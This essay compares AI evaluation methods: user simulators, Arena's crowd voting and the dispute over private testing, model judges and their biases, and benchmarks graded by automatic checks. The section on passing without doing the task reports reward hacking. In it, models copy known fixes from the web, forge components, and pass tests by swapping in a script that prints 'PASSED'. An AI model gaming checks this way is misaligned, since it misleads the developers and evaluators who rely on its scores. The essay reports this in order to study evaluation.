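In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. People wrote very short messages 29% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. They were also polite much less often and complained more directly. Simulated users tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers straight away, which makes the agent's work easier.

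The automatic check's results also differed from the customers' judgments. Customers thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and had not fully succeeded in a third of those that passed. Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because a customer can't see whether the database is correct, but a pass still doesn't imply a satisfied customer.

The choice of simulator also affects the agent's score. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate in the shop was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A developer could mistake a gap of that size for an improvement in the agent.

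They also had people from four countries try 18 of the shop tasks. On tasks where the agent had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had always failed, it succeeded 31% of the time. Part of the second difference is probably luck, since the agent could fail a task five times out of five by chance. But the difference still suggests that failure with a simulated customer is not always the agent's fault.

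Success also depended on who the customer was. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people over 55, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 members. Testing with the usual simulated customer would not have revealed these differences.

Better simulators may narrow these gaps, but improving them isn't simple. When Zhou and colleagues told a model how real customers behave, some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people got worse. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores simulated users separately from the agent, but it measures whether they follow their instructions, which even a very unrealistic customer could do perfectly.

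Simulated users are good for experiments that need thousands of repeatable conversations, such as comparing one message with five. They can also expose an agent that breaks the shop's rules or loses track of a request. They can't replace people for measuring how often an agent will succeed with the public, whether customers will like it, or whether it treats different groups equally well. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents with simulated users first, then checking a smaller set of tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds. These two studies can't show whether it would hold as well as ImageNet's did, because in each of them people talked to only one agent.

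## Can human votes or model judges replace stored answers?

The website Arena lets the public talk to two chatbots at a time and has ranked hundreds of models this way. It began in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a Berkeley research project, later became LMArena, and took its present name in early 2026.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* and the project's founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), both describe how Chatbot Arena collects votes. A visitor types any message, and two models answer side by side as Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation and then votes for A, for B, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Nobody has to store a right answer, and visitors judge what the models said.

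By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes on Arena. In 2026 Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. It had also become a business. SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) describes it as helping AI developers test their models. Arena also ranks these developers' models.

### From votes to ratings

Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead gives each model a rating R and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference:

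P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A program then finds the ratings under which the recorded votes are most probable. If A leads B by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25 and A's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 0.56) = 64%. If B also leads C by 100 points, A should beat C 76% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two.

| Lead in rating | Expected share of votes, leaving out ties |
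|---|---|
| 10 points | 51.4% |
| 50 points | 57.1% |
| 100 points | 64.0% |
| 200 points | 76.0% |
| 400 points | 90.9% |

Only the differences between ratings matter, so adding 500 points to every rating would change nothing. A rating therefore shows only whether voters prefer a model's answers to other models' answers, not whether the answers are good. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that people's standards have been rising, but the ratings could stay the same if voters became stricter with both models in every pair.

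### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025), a critical study, examined 2 million comparisons, called battles, and 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company that competes on Arena, and they disclose this in the paper.

Singh and colleagues objected mainly to private testing. A developer could enter several unreleased variants of a model under false names, see their ratings, and publish only the best. They found 27 such variants from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March. They found none from university laboratories.

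They also objected that some developers got far more of the data. Google and OpenAI received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of it because their models took part so often, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in 34% of battles, but no model from Reka, a small company, ever appeared in more than 3.3%.

Developers could gain from training on such data, because visitors repeat themselves. Of the messages that Cohere received from Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples taken from Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult messages from Arena's visitors, with another model as the judge. The share of wins against a fixed opponent rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then to 49.9%.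 On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy fell from 66.5% to 65.9%, so the extra wins didn't reflect broader knowledge.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. The operators pointed out that their rules on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it, subject to capacity. They had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than they had for OpenAI. They also objected that ArenaHard has no human voters, so the training experiment doesn't show what would happen on Arena itself. The objection is fair, but ArenaHard's rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's, so at least some of the gain would probably carry over.

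The two sides disagree less about the amount of data than the tone suggests. The operators put the share of open models at 40.9% and accused Singh and colleagues of leaving some out. But the study counts models with downloadable weights and fully open models separately, and the two figures add up to 38.6%.

Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it had officially retired only 47. This matters because visitors' questions change. English fell from over 80% of messages in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, the mix of tasks changed halfway through, and removing one model at that point changed the ranking of the others. A model that left Arena in 2023 has a rating based on what people asked in 2023. ImageNet's contest avoided this problem by scoring every entrant from 2012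 onwards on the same pictures.

### The best of ten equal variants

How much can a developer gain by testing many variants? Ratings are noisy because they rest on a limited number of votes. For a model that meets well-established opponents of about its own strength, and leaving out ties, the typical error after n votes is roughly

347 / √n points,

or 10 points after 1,200 votes. (Arena requires at least 1,000 before it lists a model.) Suppose a developer enters ten variants that are all equally good. Some get lucky voters and some don't. The highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best variant looks

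1.54 × 10 ≈ 15 points

better than it is. With 27 variants the figure is about 20. In direct comparisons 15 points is worth very little, since it corresponds to winning 52% of votes instead of 50%. On a crowded leaderboard it can still be worth several places. Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice without telling the operators, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between.

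The operators replied that those two scores' margins of error overlap, so nothing was wrong with the ratings. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection that a developer could wait for a lucky result and publish it. ImageNet's organisers had asked Baidu's team not to take part for a year over extra submissions that offered much the same advantage.

The two sides disagree most about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues report their simulation's result as about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. For gains that large, the variants' ratings would have to spread by about 65 or 27 points respectively, far more than the noise. The operators estimate a gain of 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 calculated above.

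*Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical note, explains most of the gap. It objects that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, and that benchmarks are partly meant to help developers find their best model. Suppose the true scores of ten variants have a spread of 10 points, and noise has a spread of 10 points too. The combined spread is about 14 points, so the winner looks about 22 points better than the average variant, and half of that lead is real.

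But "real" here means that Arena's voters prefer it. Two variants of a larger Cohere model both looked strong on the company's internal tests but scored 38 points apart on Arena. A developer who can try many variants there can choose the one that suits these voters, while a rival who enters one model has to guess what they will prefer.

New votes can remove the part due to luck. If the winning variant had 1,200 votes before its release and gets 3,600 afterwards, the 15 points shrink to about four if all votes count equally, and to zero if only the new ones count. Since September 2025, the site has marked such ratings as preliminary until enough new votes come in, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

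Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a limit on variants (they suggested three at a time) and publication of every score. Under its rules as of April 2026, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena still allows several variants and reports their results privately, but it promises a public list of retired models.

### Llama 4 and what voters like

The dispute over private testing followed an embarrassment earlier that month. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had risen to second place on Arena, which puzzled users because it didn't seem better than models ranked below it. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the version tested there was "optimized for conversationality" and differed slightly from the public version. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena's operators said that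 Meta should have made this clearer. They released more than 2,000 of the battles, added the public version to the site, and promised to tighten their rules.

What had Meta's version been optimised for? Arena's own researchers have studied which features of an answer attract votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added length and formatting to the rating formula, as if a long answer were a player with its own strength. They measured the difference in length as a share of the total:

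(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

This gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20, although the difference is 20 tokens in both cases. Length mattered most. After the adjustment, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

Chen, Chiang and colleagues repeated this analysis in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), adding emojis and tone. Length still had more than five times the effect of anything else they measured. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and Meta's special version of Maverick dropped in the adjusted ranking. Very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them and are disappointed when it holds back.

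Some of this may not be bias. A longer answer may contain an explanation the visitor needed, in which case adjusting for length removes some real quality. Both groups acknowledge that they only observed votes and didn't vary the answers experimentally. *Style Over Substance* (2025) gives stronger grounds for concern, because its raters preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

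In 2026 Arena began to turn some ordinary chats into comparisons halfway through. It found that voters also favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if it came from the same company as the model that gave the earlier answers. Arena now adjusts for both.

The votes still have value. Chiang and colleagues found that they agreed well with expert ratings, and a model that wins 76% of comparisons is probably better at most of what visitors ask for. Small leads are harder to interpret. The Decoder reports that Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, became suspicious when a Gemini model ranked far ahead on Arena but did worse than others when he used it, while Claude 3.5, which he found excellent, ranked much lower.

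### Models as judges

Votes are also slow to collect. A developer who changes a model would like to know within a day whether it has improved, and a language model can read 1,000 pairs of answers in that time. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), from the group behind Arena, helped make model judges common. The judge either picks the better of two answers to a question or scores a single answer. Picking is better at detecting small differences, but 50 models form 1,225 pairs to compare. Scoring requires only one reading per answer, but the scores can shift when a newer model replaces the judge.

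In 2023, GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) still cites this figure in support of model judges. It also cites a less encouraging result from another benchmark, where GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10 but could reliably distinguish only three levels of quality.

Percentages of agreement can mislead because some agreement is luck. If a person and a judge each accept 80% of answers at random, they agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Researchers therefore often report kappa,

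κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which in this case turns 80% agreement into only 0.375. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), the judge's kappa with people was between 0.17 and 0.36, against 0.69 between people. The task was different from the one in 2023, so this doesn't mean that judges have got worse, but the early figure clearly doesn't hold everywhere. The same study showed the judge a few examples of verdicts first. When three of the four examples were "yes", it accepted too many answers. When only one was, it didn't become too strict to the same degree.

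Other biases resemble those of voters, with one addition:

- **Own outputs.** *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exams, cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which judges were too generous to their own answers and to those of related models.
- **Length and order.** *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases. The old GPT-3.5 Turbo was most easily swayed by length and by which answer came first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a strong model of early 2025, was still highly susceptible to several of the 12.
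- **Style.** Feuer (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, reports that judges put style above factual accuracy and safety, and that their preferences did not correlate with separate tests of safety and knowledge.

Some of these biases are easy to counter. An organiser can ask for each verdict twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time, and can leave out any judge related to a competitor. A bias towards certain styles is harder to counter because human voters share it, and this may be partly why a judge reproduces Arena's ranking.

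### Why high agreement isn't enough

Random mistakes by a judge would shrink the differences between systems without reversing them, as random label errors do for image networks. A judge's mistakes are often not random. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing two models is more fragile than scoring one, because the judge may make different errors on each. Suppose that system B writes long, confident answers, and the judge is more likely to believe B when B is wrong:

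| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 70% | 68% |
| Right answers that the judge accepts | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong answers that the judge accepts | 10% | 25% |
| Score from the judge | 69.5% | 72.6% |
| Verdicts that are correct | 93.5% | 88.6% |

The judge is right about nine times in ten and still puts the worse system first.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated how far a judge's errors can distort a ranking. If an organiser knows only that the judge agrees with the truth a share r of the time for every system, the judge's ranking of two systems is guaranteed to be correct only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). At 85% agreement, which GPT-4 reached with experts in one early test, that is 30 percentage points. At 99% it is still two points, and the best models often differ by less.

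Judging works worst when the judge is weaker than the systems it scores. Suppose there are 100 questions with two possible answers each, and the judge gets 80 right. System A gets the same 80 right and five more, and system B gets those 85 right and another five. If the judge's answers serve as the key, A scores 95, because it matches the judge on the 80 and on the 15 that both get wrong. B matches on the 80 and on only ten wrong answers, so it scores 90. B is the better system but scores lower because it disagrees with the judge more often. Dorner and colleagues found this reversal when GPT-4 judged Claude Sonnet and artificially improved copies of it. When they used Llama 3 to judge ten leading models on MMLU, the order changed a great deal but did not reverse.

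### How much human work a corrected judge can save

The usual remedy is to have people check a small sample and measure the judge's bias on it:

corrected score = judge's average on many answers + average of (human score − judge's score) on the sample.

Suppose a model judge accepts 80% of 10,000 answers, and people who check 500 of them find that its acceptance rate is five points too high. The corrected score is 75%. This correction removes the bias, but people must check enough answers to measure it, and they must repeat the check for every new system because the bias can differ.

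Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how many human labels a model judge can replace. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, an organiser can do without at most a fraction ρ² of the human labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. If the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the system it is judging, ρ² can't exceed one half, so a test that needed 1,000 human labels would still need at least 500.

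A judge can sound accurate and still help very little. Suppose a system answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge is right 85% of the time on both good and bad answers. The judge rejects 85 of the 100 wrong answers but also 135 of the 900 right ones, so most of its rejections are mistakes. Here ρ² is about 0.26, so the organiser still needs about 740 human labels instead of 1,000.

In the experiments, the saving stayed below half except when a strong model judged a much weaker one. Using the judge's stated probabilities instead of plain verdicts helped a little. The theorem assumes that people check a random sample. It doesn't apply where judging is much easier than answering, such as when a program can run the code a model wrote. It does apply when the judges are untrained crowd workers who are less accurate than the system they assess.

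Halving the cost of human labels is still useful, and correction can help more with other goals. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) used 120 queries to a Llama judge only to find the best few candidates. Correcting the judge's bias raised the share of these candidates found from 50% to 61%, and also choosing the most informative comparisons raised it to 82%. Choosing comparisons this way without correcting the bias added only one percentage point.

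### Compared with the ImageNet challenge

| Condition | Votes on Arena | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| One task that most researchers accept | Widely followed, but visitors choose the tasks | No standard judge or instructions |
| Cheap labels from untrained people | Yes, though style sways them | Cheap verdicts, but people must check a sample |
| Automatic score with stable rankings | Not automatic; small leads are doubtful | Automatic, but unreliable among the best models |
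| Same training data for everyone | No, and some get more of Arena's data | No |
| Withheld test answers | None to withhold; most questions are new | None, but developers can train for a known judge |
| Room to improve | Ratings have no ceiling | Until models overtake the judge |
| Free access and affordable hardware | Free to enter, if there is capacity | Usually a small fee per verdict |
| Published methods and code | The ranking code is public; many entrants' methods aren't | Depends on the benchmark |
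| Trained models useful for other tasks | Yes, but they don't come from the contest | The same |
| Test items that do not depend on earlier answers | Not needed, since visitors respond live | Yes for single questions |

Arena has come closest to ImageNet's public role. Companies and journalists watch its single ranking, and it handles open-ended conversation, which stored answers never did. However, researchers can't learn from the ranking why a model won. AlexNet's win was evidence for its method because the training pictures were shared. A model that rises in Arena's ranking may have a better design, more training text, more of Arena's own data or a friendlier tone, and its developer often doesn't disclose enough for others to find out.

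Arena also can't give researchers the quick private test that ImageNet's validation pictures provided, because every new variant needs a thousand or more fresh votes. Model judges are faster, but they become unreliable as soon as the systems they score are better than they are, whereas ImageNet's labels stayed useful until networks matched them about as well as people did. Users therefore have to keep replacing the judge, and scores from old and new judges aren't comparable.

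## Has automatic checking brought the ImageNet effect to maths and code?

A program can often check an answer that it could not have produced, which avoids the main weakness of model judges. If a model writes a function that sorts names, a computer can run it on some names and check that they come out in order. Nobody has to supply an expected function for comparison, so two functions with no lines in common can both pass. In mathematics, a program can compare a final number with a known answer or verify each step of a proof.

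### From a bug report to a test result

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) built a test of this kind from GitHub, a website where programmers develop software together. Users describe problems there in posts called issues, and programmers propose code changes to fix them. The team collected about 90,000 proposed changes from 12 projects and kept 2,294, each of which had resolved an issue and made at least one of the project's tests go from failing to passing.

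One item, django-11099, comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Django is supposed to accept only usernames made of letters, digits and a few symbols. Grosse reported in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* that the pattern for a valid name ended in `$`, which in Python matches both the end of the text and the position just before a final line break. Django therefore accepted names that ended with a line break. A programmer fixed this by replacing `$` in two places with `\Z`, which matches only the very end of the text.

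A model that attempts the item gets the issue and the old code, but not the tests. A program then applies the model's patch and runs them. They have to separate cases like these:

| Username | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| maria | accepted | accepted |
| maria! | rejected | rejected |
| maria, then a line break | accepted | rejected |

The last case shows whether the bug is gone, and the other two show whether the patch broke something that used to work. The model gets credit only if every test passes. A patch that left the pattern alone and added a separate line to reject line breaks would also pass, even though it would get a low score on a word-overlap measure like BLEU for having little text in common with the human fix.

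Most items are harder than this one. The average project has 438,000 lines of code, and the average human fix changed 33 lines. Claude 2, the best model of 2023, solved 1.96% of the items.

### Final answers and proofs

FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, grades only final answers. Its problems are mostly unpublished, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the hardest group, Tier 4, as research-level mathematics. A model can run calculations while it works. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that the model then submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number, and gets one point or none. A model that spots a pattern and guesses correctly therefore scores as well as one that could prove the result.

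Proof checking closes this gap. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, selects 68 of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. Unlike ImageNet's organisers, the organisers of this benchmark don't need to know the answers. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and four other models solved none.

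AI systems had already settled several open problems by then, but Adamczewski and Bloom call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator", because outsiders don't know how many attempts failed. A fixed list of problems lets them compare the number solved with the total.

### How fast the scores rose

In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench items and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Scale AI followed in 2025 with a harder test, *SWE-Bench Pro*, which has 731 public tasks. Humanity's Last Exam, by Phan and colleagues (January 2025), contains questions from many disciplines, each with a known answer.

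| Benchmark | Early best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks | 23.3% | 80.3%, eight months later |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (January 2025) | 74.2%, with tools (November 2026) |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2. The Tier 4 figures come from *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. It reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last remaining problem and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98%. The share of Tier 4 problems that the best model failed to solve dropped from about 95% to 2.4% in 14 months, a larger proportional drop than ImageNet's winning error saw in seven years.

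Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven in June 2026, between the earlier and later scores, but this explains little of the rise. A score of 5% means two or three problems solved out of 50. Even if the models had been marked wrong on all 19 faulty problems, they would have scored only about 8% on the other 31.

### The same check as a training signal

An ImageNet label gives the right answer, whereas a test shows only whether an answer passes. Developers can still train a model on test results through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, a program runs the tests on each attempt, and the attempt earns a reward of 1 if it passes them all and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely.

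In a simple version, each attempt's weight is its reward minus the average reward for that task. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each success has a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. The method therefore needs many tasks that the model can solve some of the time.

The procedure for building SWE-bench can also supply practice tasks for models. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes how the team, which develops the Qwen models, turns GitHub changes into such tasks. A program separates each change into a fix and its tests, restores the old code, and confirms that the tests fail without the fix and pass with it. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), a benchmark of 1,632 items in seven programming languages, came with another 4,723 items for reinforcement learning and the software for making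 more.

Developers now use a benchmark's format to train models as well as measure them, as they did with ImageNet's. ImageNet's training pictures were a fixed collection, but developers can produce as many new tasks in this format as they can afford. This is training on the test task on a large scale, but it may be useful in itself, because customers also want models to fix bugs.

### Faulty tests and remembered answers

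A test can reject correct work. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 of the benchmark's 500 items that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of these. In one item, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the issue, so a model that fixed the problem with a function of any other name failed.

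The 138 were hard items, so the share for the whole benchmark is lower. But 59.4% of 138 is 82, so at least 16% of all 500 items are affected. If nobody could solve those 82 honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best reported score had already reached 80.9%.

Some models solved items that should have been close to impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them, and on one it mentioned a detail from Django's later release notes in its written reasoning. The fixes are public, so they were in training data. When OpenAI's researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash only the item number, django-11099, it reproduced details of the issue and the exact change from `$` to `\Z`.

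OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation a few months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, though many of the repairs concerned only the grading software. One task asked for a list of the applications on a Mac. The hidden test required the name "Sample", but the instructions led models to answer "Sample.app", and no model had ever passed. After engineers added the missing rule, all five systems they tried solved the task.

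The best system, Claude Opus 5, solved 99.4% of the repaired version, all but four of 642 tasks. Much of the apparent room for improvement had been due to faults in the test. Dan and colleagues rightly argue that the benchmark is still useful for comparing smaller and cheaper models, but it can no longer rank the leading models.

### Passing without doing the task

A model that can use a computer may also look up the answer during the test. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain examined this for Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own model, Composer. An AI auditor read the records of Claude Opus 4.8's 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro. In 63% of the successful attempts, Opus 4.8 had found the known fix, usually on the web, instead of working it out. When Cursor blocked web access and removed the project's later history, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%,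 and Composer 2.5's from 74.7% to 54.0%.

The first drop is smaller than you would expect from the 63%. The looked-up fixes accounted for about 55 percentage points of the original score, but the score fell by only 14, so the model could probably have solved most of those tasks unaided. The cheating does affect rankings, though. On a related benchmark in several programming languages, Composer 2.5 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 2.8 points with open access and trailed it by 4.5 without.

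Blocking web access doesn't prevent all cheating. Dan and colleagues found that some models, unable to download a software component, forged one. They also showed that under the original rules a script could get full marks on a task by replacing the Python program with one that prints "PASSED", without editing any of the project's code. They now copy each patch to a clean machine before testing it.

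Cheating is more harmful in training, because rewarding it teaches the model to cheat again. The Qwen Team found that attempts in which the model retrieved a stored solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. After the team filtered out unclear tasks and penalised suspicious behaviour, the share of benchmark tasks that the model passed by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share it solved properly rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

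Even an honest patch that passes every test may not be good enough to use. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, asked four people who maintain projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by models from 2024 and 2025, without telling them who had written each one. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, some because the code was untidy and others because it didn't work or broke something else. METR adjusted this figure for the reviewers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human fixes that the projects had adopted. METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on the models' ability, because the models had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human programmer would.

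### How far this resembles ImageNet

Checkable tasks have reproduced ImageNet's quick, cheap scoring and done more than ImageNet did to give models practice, but they haven't reproduced its fair comparison of methods. SWE-bench came with 19,000 training items from other projects, but nobody had to use them. The leading developers train on private data and publish little about how they do it. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. The jump on FrontierMath's Tier 4 is overwhelming evidence that models got better at such problems, but outsiders can't tell which method was responsible, just as they can't when a model rises in Arena's ranking.

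The rankings are also less stable. Pigott (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, tested models on 100 tasks that engineers had written for the purpose, and kept 76 of them private to prevent leaks:

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | ExpertCrowd-SWE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 46.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 40.0% |

Fable was slightly ahead of Astra on one test and 17 points behind on the other. This may be partly because Pigott chose tasks that current models found hard and the models used different tools in the two studies. The best model on the new test, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 67.3%, so models still have room to improve.

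### Scoring by written criteria

No program can run a condolence letter, a short story or a piece of advice and report whether it works. The same is true of most conversation, apart from requests with a definite outcome such as a refund. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that checkable rewards depend on a verifiable right answer. For other tasks, researchers have tried rubrics, which are lists of written criteria that a model judge applies one at a time. The score is the weighted share of criteria that a text meets:

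score = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where cⱼ is 1 if the text meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that an ordinary checkable reward is a rubric with a single criterion, such as "the tests pass".

Take two letters announcing that a meeting has moved to Friday:

| Criterion | Weight | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives Friday as the new day | 5 | yes | no |
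| Explains the change | 2 | no | yes |
| Apologises | 2 | no | yes |
| Has fewer than 100 words | 1 | yes | yes |
| Score | | 6/10 | 5/10 |

Letter A can use any wording, so the rubric avoids BLEU's main fault. But if the first weight were 3 instead of 5, A would score 4/8 and B 5/8, so B would win despite giving the wrong day. Somebody has to choose the criteria and their weights, and the judge can still be wrong about whether a text meets the criteria.

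The results so far are encouraging but limited. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study that used checkable rewards for problems with fixed answers and rubrics for open questions. Training on both worked better than training on either alone. The Qwen Team used rubrics for web pages because tests can't check whether a layout looks right. Judges that only read the code could be fooled by models that wrote more of it. A judge that opened the page in a browser and clicked through it was harder to fool, but this method can't be used on a story or a letter.

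The Qwen Team also concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, because the model eventually learns to satisfy the criteria without doing what people wanted. Developers therefore have to keep revising their rubrics, just as they have to keep replacing model judges.
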